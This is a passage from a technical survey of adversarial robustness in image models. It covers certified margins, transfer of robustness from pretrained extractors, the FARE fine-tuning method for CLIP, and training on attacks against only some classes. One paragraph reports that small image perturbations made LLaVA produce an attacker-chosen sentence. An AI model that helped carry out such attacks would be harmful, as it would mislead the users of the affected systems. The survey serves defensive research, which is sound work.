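By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths. The attack can therefore lower the difference by at most ‖W_y − W_j‖₂ times S(x). Class y stays ahead of every rival if

$$S(x)\,\|W_y-W_j\|_2\;<\;m_j\qquad\text{for every } j\neq y$$

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.8, the weight difference has length 2.5 and the margin is 3. The attack can lower the margin by at most 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0, so the prediction is certified against this rival. If the weight difference has length 5, the limit is 4.0, which exceeds the margin, so the prediction is not certified. It may still be robust, because the attacker may be unable to move the features in the direction that hurts this head. A certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable, but the prediction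 may still be wrong.

Geometrically, the criterion means that the prediction is safe if the attacker cannot move the features as far as the boundary between the two classes. The distance to that boundary is the margin divided by the length of the weight difference, which is 1.2 in the case with a certificate and 0.6 in the other. Multiplying all the head's weights by ten changes neither distance. Dividing all the features by ten makes sensitivity ten times smaller but also brings the boundary ten times closer, so a low sensitivity shows little about robustness unless the scale of the features is also known.

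In the three-coordinate example, an attacker can move h₁ by 0.2 and h₂ by 2.2, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.21. Both classifiers have a boundary at distance 1, so the criterion certifies neither. This is correct for the downstream head, but the source classifier is perfectly robust. It fails only because the criterion counts movement in h₂, which the source classifier does not use.

When the features are a linear function of the input, combining the extractor with the head before measuring the effect of an attack avoids this waste. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives the exact condition for two classes. If the features are Ax and the head's weights are u, the prediction is safe from an L∞ attack of size ε when the margin exceeds ε times the sum of the absolute values in Aᵀu. This product is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the source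 classifier, well below its margin of 1, and 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 for the downstream head. A deep extractor is not linear, and no comparably simple formula gives the effect of the worst attack.

### A bound on the loss for any task

The other theorem of Nern and colleagues limits how much an attack can raise the average loss. It also covers regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. For the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, the argument has two steps. The loss on an image changes by at most twice the largest change in any class score, and each score changes by at most the length of that class's weight vector times S(x). Averaging over n images and allowing for sampling error gives

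$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}-\mathcal{L}\;\le\;C_1\,\|W\|_*\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}S(x_i)\;+\;C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

Here 𝓛 and 𝓛_adv are the expected losses without and with an attack. For cross-entropy, C₁ is 2 and ‖W‖_* is the length of the longest weight vector in the head. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − ρ over the choice of images. Nern and colleagues call the average of S(x) over a set of images the adversarial sensitivity score. Anyone can compute it before choosing a downstream task, because it requires images but no labels or head.

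The theorem assumes that the loss changes by at most C₁ times the change in the network's output and never exceeds C₂. Cross-entropy has no fixed upper limit, so C₂ must come from the range of scores that the network can produce. The images must be drawn independently from the downstream distribution after the network is fixed, so they cannot include those used to train the head. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 1.4% of C₂. Almost all of the bound's looseness comes from the sensitivity term.

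### How tight the bounds are

Nern and colleagues tested both theorems with two public networks, one adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet. They froze the features and trained linear heads for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene, such as forest or street). They attacked with 20-step PGD, using an L∞ budget of 8 for the CIFAR-100 network and 1 for the ImageNet network.

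| Source | Downstream | Average sensitivity | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
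| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the criterion withstood the attack, as the theorem requires, but so did many images that did not meet it. In the best case, transfer from ImageNet to Intel Image, at most two thirds of the robustly classified images met the criterion, and for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 at most a third did. Another table in the same work gives somewhat different shares for the CIFAR-100 network (11.3%, 4.6% and 27.1%), so the exact figures are uncertain.

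The loss bound is looser. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the cross-entropy of the CIFAR-100 network's head by 0.74. The longest weight vector had length 4.4, so the bound allows a rise of 2 × 4.4 × 0.98, or about 8.6. A classifier that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.3, so the bound gives almost no information about whether the classifier is usable. Across the six pairings, the bound was 12 to 55 times the measured rise.

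Part of the gap arises because the two sides of the inequality involve different attacks. An attack on the features moves them as far as possible in any direction, while an attack on the classifier moves them toward a class boundary. The bound assumes that the features move the maximum distance and that they move toward a boundary, as it did for the source classifier in the three-coordinate example.

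The average sensitivity is more useful as a warning that robustness may not transfer than as a bound. For the CIFAR-100 network, it was 1.0 on CIFAR-100 itself and about the same on CIFAR-10 and Intel Image, where much of the robustness transferred. For the ImageNet network, it was 1.27 on ImageNet and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, where an attack with a budget of 1 reduced accuracy from 87% to 0%. The Fashion-MNIST result is close to a real instance of the three-coordinate example, because the source network is robust and the new head is accurate on clean inputs, but the attack removes all of that accuracy.

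Much of the low robustness may come from enlarging small images to the 256×256 pixels that the ImageNet network expects. When Nern and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images only to 128×128, robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%, while clean accuracy fell by six points. Sensitivity fell only from 15.7 to 12.7, and still almost no image met the criterion. Sensitivity therefore poorly predicts how much robustness changing the set-up will add. Another robust ImageNet network, which Shafahi and colleagues trained, kept a higher robust accuracy on enlarged CIFAR-10 images at five times the budget.

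In a more controlled test, Nern and colleagues added noise or blur to CIFAR-100 images and trained a new head on each altered set. Strong blur raised the sensitivity of the CIFAR-100 network from 0.835 to 1.195 and lowered robust accuracy from 46.8% to 35.5%. Noise had a smaller effect in the same direction. The source network, the classes and the budget stayed the same, so the images alone account for the change.

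Results were similar for regression tasks. Nern and colleagues trained small networks to predict the orientation of a shape in a synthetic image, then trained linear heads to predict its size and position. Under an L∞ attack, average sensitivity was 2.29 with adversarial pretraining, 23.80 with ordinary pretraining and 29.25 with no pretraining. Adversarial pretraining on orientation had also made the features more stable for predicting size and position on images of the same kind.

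The bound depends on the length of the weight vectors, so Nern and colleagues also penalised large weights in the head. With the penalty, the attack raised the loss less in five of the six pairings and by the same amount in the sixth. This supports the penalty less than it appears to, because shrinking all the weights of a head by the same factor usually makes the loss respond less to an attack but changes none of the predictions, and so leaves robust accuracy unchanged.

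### Fine-tuning and feature drift

Both theorems apply to whatever extractor the finished network contains. A sensitivity that someone measured before fine-tuning may no longer be valid afterwards, but it can still give a limit if the features have not moved far. Let g be the old extractor and g′ the new one, and suppose that they differ by at most Δ on the clean image and on every allowed perturbation of it. The triangle inequality gives

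$$\|g'(x+\delta)-g'(x)\|\;\le\;\|g'(x+\delta)-g(x+\delta)\|+\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|+\|g(x)-g'(x)\|\;\le\;S(x)+2\Delta$$

Fine-tuning can therefore raise sensitivity by at most 2Δ. The prediction in the earlier example had sensitivity 0.8, weight difference 2.5 and margin 3. If Δ is 0.3, sensitivity may be as high as 1.4, and an attack might lower the margin by 1.4 × 2.5 = 3.5. The prediction is then no longer certified, even if fine-tuning leaves the margin and weight difference unchanged. With those values, it stays certified only if Δ is below 0.2.

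The limit is looser when the head does not change. The new features of an attacked image then lie at most S(x) + Δ from the old features of the clean image, and we can compare this distance with the old margin. With the same numbers, 1.1 × 2.5 = 2.75, which is less than 3, so the prediction remains certified. Replacing the extractor under an existing head is therefore easier to justify than adapting both together.

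The inequality requires the old and new features to match on attacked images as well as clean ones, so it does not explain why Shafahi and colleagues' feature penalty works with only clean images.

Without such a penalty, fine-tuning can change the features substantially. When Nern and colleagues fine-tuned the whole CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-10 images, average sensitivity rose from 0.98 to 8.93 and robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 3.9%. If these estimates are about right, fine-tuning must have moved the features by an average of at least 4 at some point within the perturbation budget, roughly four times the original sensitivity.

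Training the head first and then the whole network gave a lower sensitivity, 6.44, but an even lower robust accuracy, 1.4%, because the head had larger weights. Its longest weight vector had length 4.42, compared with 1.31 after ordinary fine-tuning, so the same change in the features changed the scores more.

The ImageNet network showed the opposite pattern, because its features were so fragile on small images that clean training could improve them. On Fashion-MNIST, full fine-tuning lowered sensitivity from 53.2 to 9.0 and raised robust accuracy from 0% to 63.5%, again at a budget of 1. The inequality limits the harm fine-tuning can do but does not predict such gains. Nern and colleagues suggest that high sensitivity before transfer may be a sign that a developer should fine-tune the extractor.

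### Limits that no head can overcome

The margin criterion gives a sufficient condition for robustness with a linear head. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, instead proved a limit on what any head can achieve, linear or not. They measure how much the features Z reveal about an input X by the mutual information I(X;Z), which is zero when the features reveal nothing. The representation vulnerability RV_ε(g) is the largest amount of this information that an attacker can remove by moving every input by at most ε.

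If a task has K equally common classes, their theorem states that every head h satisfies

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{\varepsilon}(h\circ g)\;\ge\;1-\frac{I(X;Z)-RV_{\varepsilon}(g)+\ln 2}{\ln K}$$

The adversarial risk on the left is the share of inputs on which some allowed perturbation causes an error. The difference I(X;Z) − RV_ε(g) is the information that remains after the worst attack. When too little remains to tell K classes apart, some errors are unavoidable.

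The limit is easiest to read as a ceiling on robust accuracy. In the most robust CIFAR-10 network that Zhu and colleagues measured, the class scores retained an estimated 1.08 units of information under attack, which gives a ceiling of (1.08 + 0.69) / 2.30, or 77%. Their robust networks reached about 50%. For ordinary networks, the remaining information and the robust accuracy were both close to zero, and the ceiling was about 30%. With two classes, ln K equals ln 2, so the ceiling is never below 100%. The theorem therefore does not rule out any accuracy in the three-coordinate example, although no head there can exceed 50%.

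Zhu and colleagues approximated these ceilings, using a neural network to estimate the information and a PGD search to find the damaging inputs. The network can underestimate the information, which makes a ceiling too low, and the search can miss more damaging inputs, which makes the ceiling too high.

They also trained extractors on unlabeled CIFAR-10 images to keep as much information as possible under attack. With a small two-layer head trained on clean images, robust accuracy was 14.06%, compared with 0.22% for an extractor trained to keep information without attacks. Training the head adversarially raised robust accuracy to 31.52% with the first extractor and 15.08% with the second, but clean accuracy with the second fell from 58.77% to 29.75%. A robust head could therefore only partly compensate for fragile features. The extractor and head were trained on the same dataset, so the experiment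 shows that stable features help but does not test transfer to a new dataset.

*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for world models, which predict how a robot's surroundings will change after each action. An encoder turns a camera image into features, and a predictor computes the next features from the current ones and the chosen action. If an attacker can make two situations produce the same features, and some action has different results in the two, no predictor can be right about both. This is the same collision as in the three-coordinate example, with a predictor in place of the head.

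Their experiments agree with the theorem. Adversarially training the predictor on a fragile encoder added little or no robustness and noticeably lowered performance when there was no attack. Adversarially training the encoder restored most of the robot's ability to plan under attack in the two models where they compared the methods.

### Training directly for low sensitivity

If robustness depends on stable features, a developer can train for them without specifying any classes. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Robust CLIP* for CLIP, a pair of encoders that place images and text in a common feature space. To classify images for a new task without training a head, a user writes a short description of each class, and CLIP picks the one whose features are closest in direction to the image's features. The features of the descriptions act as the rows of a linear head, so the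 margin criterion applies here too.

Their method, FARE, starts from a copy of the original image encoder φ_org and fine-tunes the copy φ to reduce the loss

$$L(x)\;=\;\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Every allowed version z of an image should have nearly the same features that the original encoder gave the clean image x. Both φ(x) and φ(z) lie within √L of those original features, so they are at most 2√L apart, and the sensitivity of the new encoder is at most 2√L. For a head built for the original encoder, the relevant distance is √L, because the head's margin is measured from the original features. Low loss also preserves behaviour on clean images, so a developer can replace the encoder without retraining the systems that use it.

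Schlarmann and colleagues trained their encoder on ImageNet without labels for two passes through the data, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. They then tested it on 13 other datasets with the first two attacks of AutoAttack. They compared their method with TeCoA, an earlier one by Mao and colleagues that trains adversarially on the ImageNet labels. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

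| Image encoder (training budget) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 2 | Robust accuracy, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2) | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2) | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4) | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4) | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE clearly preserves more clean accuracy than TeCoA, as one would expect from a method that ignores the ImageNet classes. Its advantage in robustness is less certain. At a budget of 4, its half-point lead comes almost entirely from PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes. The FARE encoder did no better than guessing on PCAM, scoring 50.0% without an attack and 50.2% with one. Without PCAM, both methods average about 31%.

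The stronger result is that robustness carried over without adversarial examples from the new tasks. Under attacks with a budget of 4, the FARE encoder kept about half of its average clean accuracy on the new datasets, close to the 47% it kept on ImageNet. It did much worse on some kinds of image. On satellite photographs, its clean accuracy was 18.3%, compared with 62.6% for the original encoder, so there was little accuracy left for an attack to remove.

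Schlarmann and colleagues also put the new encoder into LLaVA, a system that answers questions about images by passing CLIP features to a language model. With the original encoder, perturbations within a budget of 2 made LLaVA produce a sentence of the attacker's choice in all 150 trials, but no attack succeeded at that budget with either FARE encoder. Neither theorem of Nern and colleagues covers this result, because a language model is very different from a linear head and its output may change a lot when the features change slightly.

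Later methods also hold attacked features close to the original clean ones. According to *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), LORE makes this closeness an explicit constraint and extends it to DINOv2, another general image encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) adds a robust text encoder, and *RLBind* (2025) builds on FARE for encoders that also handle other kinds of input. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has robust versions of the same encoder learn from one another, then merges their weights.

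Rathbun and colleagues used FARE to make the world models described above much more robust. In one test, an attacker tried to make a world model rate the wrong plan more highly. The attack succeeded in 63% to 90% of cases with the original encoders and in 7% to 15% with FARE. Unlike Schlarmann and colleagues, they found it important to train on images from the task itself rather than on a general collection such as ImageNet, so low sensitivity on general images was evidently not enough.

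### Measured sensitivity and its origin

The margin criterion proves robustness only if S(x) is the true maximum or an upper bound on it. Nern and colleagues, like most others, estimated S(x) with PGD, which gives only a lower bound because a stronger attack might move the features further. An image that meets the criterion with an estimated S(x) is therefore not strictly certified, although all such images withstood the attacks in their tests.

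Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, show how large the error can be. They attacked the features of a protected CLIP encoder with an L2 budget of 8 and counted an image as safe if the cosine similarity between its clean and attacked features stayed above 0.5. Under PGD, 79.8% of images were safe, but only 5.4% were safe under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

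Xia and colleagues also prove a limit that does not depend on any attack. They average the features over many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let c be the average cosine similarity between noisy and clean features, and s = (1 + c)/2. For every attack within an L2 budget of ε, the similarity between the averaged features of the attacked image and the original clean features is at least

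$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(s)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

provided that Φ⁻¹(s) exceeds ε/σ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a budget of 0.25 guarantees a similarity of 0.57, and a budget of 0.5 guarantees only 0.22. For heads that compare directions, as CLIP's do, they convert this limit into a certificate for the prediction.

The guaranteed range is much smaller than the range in which known attacks fail. With added modules that reduce the effect of noise, 94.3% of images had a guaranteed similarity above 0.5 at a budget of 0.25, but only 0.8% did at 0.75. At a budget of 1, the APGD attack still failed on every image. Estimating s also took 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Certified training also replaces estimates with proofs, by building a provable limit into the network's own training.

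Even an exact value of S(x) would not explain why it is small on images from a new task. Adversarial training rewarded the CIFAR-100 network for stability only on its training images, yet the network was about as stable on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet network was fairly stable on photographs of scenes but extremely unstable on enlarged pictures of clothing. The proofs of Nern and colleagues do not link sensitivity on new images to training on the source task.

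## Transfer to classes that were never attacked in training

Moving a network to a new task changes the classes, the head and often the kind of image together, so it is hard to tell which change causes a loss of robustness. A more controlled test keeps the same task and network but leaves some classes out of adversarial training. If a network has to learn robustness separately for each class, it should not be robust on the classes left out.

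Omran and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Systematic Robustness for Scalable Visual Recognition*, argued that robust behaviour can scale only if it carries over between classes a model already knows. They called this systematic robustness and tested for it by excluding some combinations of classes and image attributes from training. For example, a network might see blurred cats but only sharp trucks in training, then have to recognise a blurred truck. They studied image corruptions, rotations and abstract depictions of objects, and found that these may be harder to handle than earlier results had suggested. Omran and Schiele then studied the same question for adversarial attacks with Losch and colleagues.

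### Attacking part of the training set

Losch and colleagues call their method subset adversarial training. It fixes the split into A and B before training starts, and minimises

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,w_A\,\mathbf{1}_A(x,y)\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;+\;w_B\,\mathbf{1}_B(x,y)\,L(\theta,x,y)\Big]$$

The indicator 𝟏_A is 1 for an image in A and 0 otherwise, and 𝟏_B does the same for B. An image in A therefore contributes its loss under attack, and an image in B contributes its ordinary loss. The weights w_A and w_B set how much each part counts, and both are 1 unless stated otherwise. Because the split is fixed, the network never trains on adversarial versions of the images in B. Many methods for speeding up adversarial training also skip the attack on some images, but they usually reselect those images during training, so the network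 may eventually train on an adversarial version of every image.

They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet that excludes near-duplicates such as similar dog breeds. The training attack was seven-step PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 for the CIFAR datasets and 3 for ImageNet-200. Spread evenly over a CIFAR image, a budget of 0.5 changes each pixel value by about 2.3 on a 0–255 scale. The robust accuracies are therefore not comparable with those Shafahi and colleagues measured at an L∞ budget of 8.

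During training, the researchers ran AutoAttack on a tenth of the validation images to choose the most robust version of each network. They then tested that version on the other nine tenths.

### One attacked class

Losch and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, each with adversarial examples for a single class. A network with no adversarial training had about 0% robust accuracy on every class. The network trained with attacks on cats alone averaged 37.8% robust accuracy on the other nine classes. The lowest average of the ten was 17.1%, for the network trained with attacks on cars alone.

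The table combines these averages with the results for individual classes. For each class, the fourth column averages over the nine networks trained with attacks on another class, so it measures how much robustness the class gains from those attacks.

| Class | Robust accuracy on it, attacking only it | Average on the other nine, attacking only it | Average on it, attacking only one other class | Robust accuracy on it, attacking all ten |
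|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50% | 37.8% | 7% | 41% |
| Dog | 61% | 34.9% | 18% | 53% |
| Bird | 80% | 34.3% | 18% | 53% |
| Deer | 84% | 34.2% | 11% | 60% |
| Frog | 93% | 28.4% | 21% | 77% |
| Horse | 89% | 27.3% | 41% | 79% |
| Plane | 89% | 25.7% | 33% | 77% |
| Ship | 92% | 24.5% | 33% | 81% |
| Truck | 92% | 21.9% | 48% | 81% |
| Car | 94% | 17.1% | 55% | 85% |

Full adversarial training averages 72% on the nine classes other than cat, so attacking only cats recovers about half of that. For car, the share is about a quarter.

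Visual similarity between classes only partly predicted transfer. Attacking cars during training gave 35% robust accuracy on trucks, compared with 3% to 9% on birds, cats, deer and dogs. But attacking cats gave 53% on trucks, and attacking birds gave 56%. Car was the least useful of the nine other classes to attack for protecting trucks, and truck was the least useful for protecting cars.

Trucks and cars gain a lot of robustness when almost any other class is attacked in training, while cats gain very little from any. The classes that are most useful to attack also tend to gain least from attacks on others. The figure for a given pair therefore depends at least as much on the class being tested as on the class in A, so comparisons between attacked classes have to use the same test class, as the comparison for trucks does.

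Each attacked class also did better than under full adversarial training, by 8 points for dogs and up to 27 for birds. A plausible reason, which Losch and colleagues did not test, is that the network was trained on perturbed images with only one label, so it became more likely to predict that label whenever an image looked perturbed. An attacker could then push a truck towards "car" more easily than towards "bird", which would explain the poor transfer between the two vehicles.

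Transfer depends strongly on the budget. At a budget of 0.25, robust accuracy on the unattacked classes ranged from 27.6% (attacking cars) to 59.0% (attacking deer). At 1.0, it ranged from 3.1% (attacking cars) to 14.1% (attacking dogs). Car was the worst class to attack each time, but the ranking of the more useful classes changed.

Transfer also depends on the training method. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty, with weight β, for any difference between the predictions on a clean image and on its attacked version. With cat as the only attacked class, a β of 12 raised robust accuracy on the other nine classes from 37.8% to 42.9% but lowered overall clean accuracy by ten points. A β of 1 lowered robust accuracy on those nine classes to 32.0%.

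Robustness can transfer even from a class outside the original task. Losch and colleagues added an eleventh class to CIFAR-10, built from related CIFAR-100 classes, and attacked only that class during training. When the added class consisted of 2,500 rodent images, less than 5% of the training data, robust accuracy on the ten original classes reached 33.3%.

### Hard classes and weak classes

On CIFAR-10, robustness transfers best from classes that are hard to classify. Losch and colleagues measured difficulty without adversarial training, using the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions averaged over many stages of its training. Entropy is high when the network spreads its confidence over several labels. Cats and dogs had the highest entropy, and cars and trucks the lowest. Among the eleventh classes, those with higher entropy also transferred more robustness.

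Attacking hard classes in training could look better simply because it changed how many clean images the network classified correctly. To control for this, Losch and colleagues also measured the share of correctly classified clean images on which AutoAttack failed, and hard classes kept their advantage.

The four hardest classes on CIFAR-10 are all animals, so either their difficulty or something about animals could be responsible. The larger datasets help a little to separate these explanations. On CIFAR-100 the hardest classes are again mostly animals, such as otters, lizards and seals, and the easiest include roads and motorcycles. On ImageNet-200, however, spatulas, shovels and syringes are among the hardest, and flamingos and monarch butterflies are among the easiest. The researchers suspect that the hard objects are difficult to tell apart because people often appear in the photographs.

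Robustness is uneven between classes even when training attacks all of them. *TRIX* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2025) measured this with AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES had an average robust accuracy of 49.74% on CIFAR-10 but only 23.11% on its worst class. The corresponding figures on CIFAR-100 were 25.63% and 1.49%. As the budget increased, accuracy on cats, birds and deer fell quickly, while accuracy on cars and trucks fell much more slowly.

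Cats, birds and deer are also among the classes that gained least in the single-class experiments, so part of that weakness is unrelated to transfer. This doesn't explain all of it, because attacks on one other class gave cars about two thirds of the robust accuracy they have under full adversarial training, but gave cats about a sixth.

Medi and colleagues attribute the weakness of such classes to features that overlap with those of other classes. Their training method uses the strongest attacks on weak classes and milder ones, aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label, on strong classes. It also adjusts each class's budget and weight. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the worst class rose to 32.65%, while the average slipped to 49.09%. On CIFAR-100, the worst class reached only 2.89%, so the gap remains almost as wide as before.

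The same unevenness appears with all of ImageNet. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on adversarial examples and attacked it with 40-step PGD at an L∞ budget of about 8. The average error was 70.32%, with a standard deviation of 15.77 points across classes. On clean images, adversarial training increased the standard deviation across classes from 15.65 to 17.78 points.

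Amerehi and Healy then gave perturbed images an additional label marking them as perturbed. The error under attack fell to 32.70%, but the spread between classes hardly changed, at 15.33 points. The error on clean images was 26.70%, and a gap of only six points is surprisingly small for this perturbation budget. They attacked the network only with PGD, so the error may well be much higher under a stronger attack.

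### More classes and larger datasets

Losch and colleagues tested how transfer grows with the number of attacked classes by moving classes into A in order of difficulty, in the reverse order, and at random. On all three datasets, and for every size of A, the network had some robustness on the classes in B. Robust accuracy on B was highest when they attacked the hardest classes first and lowest when they attacked the easiest first.

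This comparison overstates the benefit of attacking the hard classes. With eight CIFAR-10 classes in A, the hardest-first order leaves only cars and trucks in B, which gain robustness from adversarial training on almost any other class. An easiest-first order leaves cats and dogs. Some of the difference in robust accuracy on B must therefore come from which classes remain in B rather than which were attacked in training.

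Robust accuracy over all classes avoids the problem, because every network is tested on the same images. On CIFAR-10, the hardest-first order still beat the average of ten random choices until A contained eight classes. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, random choices did about as well as the hardest-first order, and on ImageNet-200 even the hardest-first and easiest-first orders differed little. A developer with a large and varied dataset would therefore gain little by ranking its classes first. However, the comparison used only five random choices on CIFAR-100 and three on ImageNet-200, so it could have missed small advantages.

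### Attacking half of the images

Splitting by class is an inefficient way to save computation, because whole classes go without adversarial examples. Losch and colleagues therefore also split the data by image, so that each class could have some images in A and some in B. Robustness then rose much faster as A grew. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with the hardest images in A.

| Share of training images attacked | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
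|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| 20% | 91.2% | 59.1% |
| 30% | 90.5% | 63.3% |
| 50% | 89.4% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 89.2% | 69.0% |

Attacking only half of the training images recovered 96% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training, and results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 were similar. Attacking the hardest images worked much better than attacking the easiest, but only about as well as attacking a random selection.

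This is weaker evidence of transfer than the single-class runs. An unattacked picture of a cat may gain its robustness from attacks on other pictures of cats. Any adversarial training is meant to generalize this way, since the test images are new. No class is entirely in B, so these figures show how redundant the attacks on a training set are, but provide little evidence about whether robustness transfers between classes.

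Hard images can also be a bad choice. With an L∞ budget of 8 and only the hardest tenth of the images in A, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fell to 0%. This resembled the sudden failures of training with one-step attacks. A longer training attack with smaller steps reduced the problem but did not remove it, and it never occurred with easy or random images.

Others have reported that similar methods reduce computation. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) describes using a simple attack to find the training images most prone to attack, then training adversarially on those alone. Training was 2 to 3.5 times faster, with comparable robustness. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attacked a quarter of each batch, preferring images near a class boundary. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was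 40.25%, compared with 38.02% when they attacked every image and 30.23% when they chose the quarter at random.

That large penalty for random choice is at odds with the results of Losch and colleagues, but Ye and colleagues used a less demanding test. Their attack was probably weak, because even their network trained without attacks kept 11.55% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8, where Shafahi and colleagues had measured 0.00% for an ordinary network. They also chose a new quarter of the images to attack for each batch, so any image may have been attacked at some point during training. Their method may save time (198.5 minutes against 255.6), but the results can't show whether robustness carries over to images that were never attacked.

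### Partial attacks and downstream tasks

Losch and colleagues next tested whether a network trained on few adversarial examples could still transfer robustness to a new task. They used fixed-feature transfer with one hidden layer in the head, and split only the source task into A and B.

Robust accuracy after transfer depended heavily on the weights in the objective. When A contained 10 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and both weights were 1, images in A made up a tenth of the total weight, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after transfer was only 8%. Setting w_A to |B|/|A|, here 9, gave A and B equal total weight and raised robust accuracy to 30%.

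Equal influence gives the attacked images too little weight as A grows. With 90 classes in A, the same rule sets w_A to 1/9, so the attacked images have only half of the total weight although they are nine tenths of the data. Losch and colleagues therefore multiplied the rule by a factor that rises from 2 to 10 with the size of A. With 10 attacked classes, the weight is then 18, and images in A have two thirds of the total. With 90 attacked classes, it is 1.1, which is almost the same as no weighting. This scheme gave the best robustness on CIFAR-10.

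It also raised robust accuracy on the attacked classes and on CIFAR-10, but sharply lowered robust accuracy on the classes in B. The network was more robust on CIFAR-10 than on B, even though it had seen clean images of B throughout training and none of CIFAR-10.

The head probably explains much of the difference. Training put little weight on B, so the source network's clean accuracy on B fell as well, which lowers robust accuracy too. If the head also favours the classes in A whenever an image looks perturbed, robust accuracy on B falls further. Transfer to CIFAR-10 replaces this head with a newly trained one that treats all the new classes alike, so only the extractor's robustness matters.

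If this reading is correct, training a new head on clean images of B with the features frozen should restore robustness on B. The study does not include that test. Shafahi and colleagues ran a similar one when they measured transfer between the two halves of CIFAR-100. Its partial success is consistent with this reading but does not isolate the effect of the weights.

With the heavier weighting, attacking 30% of the source images gave nearly the same downstream robustness as attacking all of them. This held for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, and from ImageNet-200 to Caltech-256 and Flowers. On CIFAR-10 and Flowers, the partly attacked source did slightly better than the fully attacked one. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, attacking 10% of the CIFAR-100 images matched attacking all of them, at about 20% robust accuracy, and attacking 30% gave about 22%. Results were similar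 with a one-step training attack and with an L∞ budget of 8. When the source data was split by class, robustness approached the level reached by attacking all the images more slowly.

All these runs use a network with full adversarial training on the *source* task as the baseline. A network that matches it is as robust downstream as full source training can make it, but may still be far less robust than one adversarially trained on the downstream task. Clean and robust accuracy also rose together downstream, whereas on the source task one usually rose while the other fell. Some of the gain may therefore come from better features for the new task.

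Losch and colleagues suggest that partial attacks could be useful for foundation models, the large general-purpose networks whose training sets are too big to attack in full. Their evidence, published in 2024, comes from two modest-sized ResNets and source datasets of fewer than 260,000 images. Their code repository also contains a training script for a much larger network, a Wide-ResNet-70-16, but only for CIFAR-10. The 2025 studies of class-wise gaps attack every class in training, so they don't test whether robustness transfers to unattacked classes.

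### Conjectures about the cause

Attacking only cats during training also makes a network more robust to attacks on trucks, so the network cannot be learning robustness separately for each class. Similarity between classes does not fully explain this transfer either, because attacking birds in training protects trucks more than attacking cars does. An explanation must also account for why attacking cats improves robustness on the other classes about twice as much as attacking cars does. It must treat the feature extractor and the head separately, because otherwise it will wrongly predict that robustness on B and robustness on downstream tasks rise and fall together.

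Losch and colleagues expected images near a class boundary to contribute most, because training on them should push the boundary further away. Random selections did just as well, so they concluded that closeness to the boundary plays a minor part and conjectured that the diversity of the attacked images matters more. This conjecture fits the results on ImageNet-200 and Flowers, where random selection was most competitive. But they did not measure diversity or vary it independently of difficulty. Also, attacking only pictures of cats in training, which are not very diverse, recovered half of the robustness on nine other classes.

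They also conjecture that a few adversarial examples are enough to learn all the robust features that carry over to downstream tasks. The 30% result is consistent with this, but they did not identify those features or check whether the same ones protect the unattacked classes. The explanation based on features shared between classes is more specific, because attacking cat images in training could change features that the model also uses to recognize trucks.

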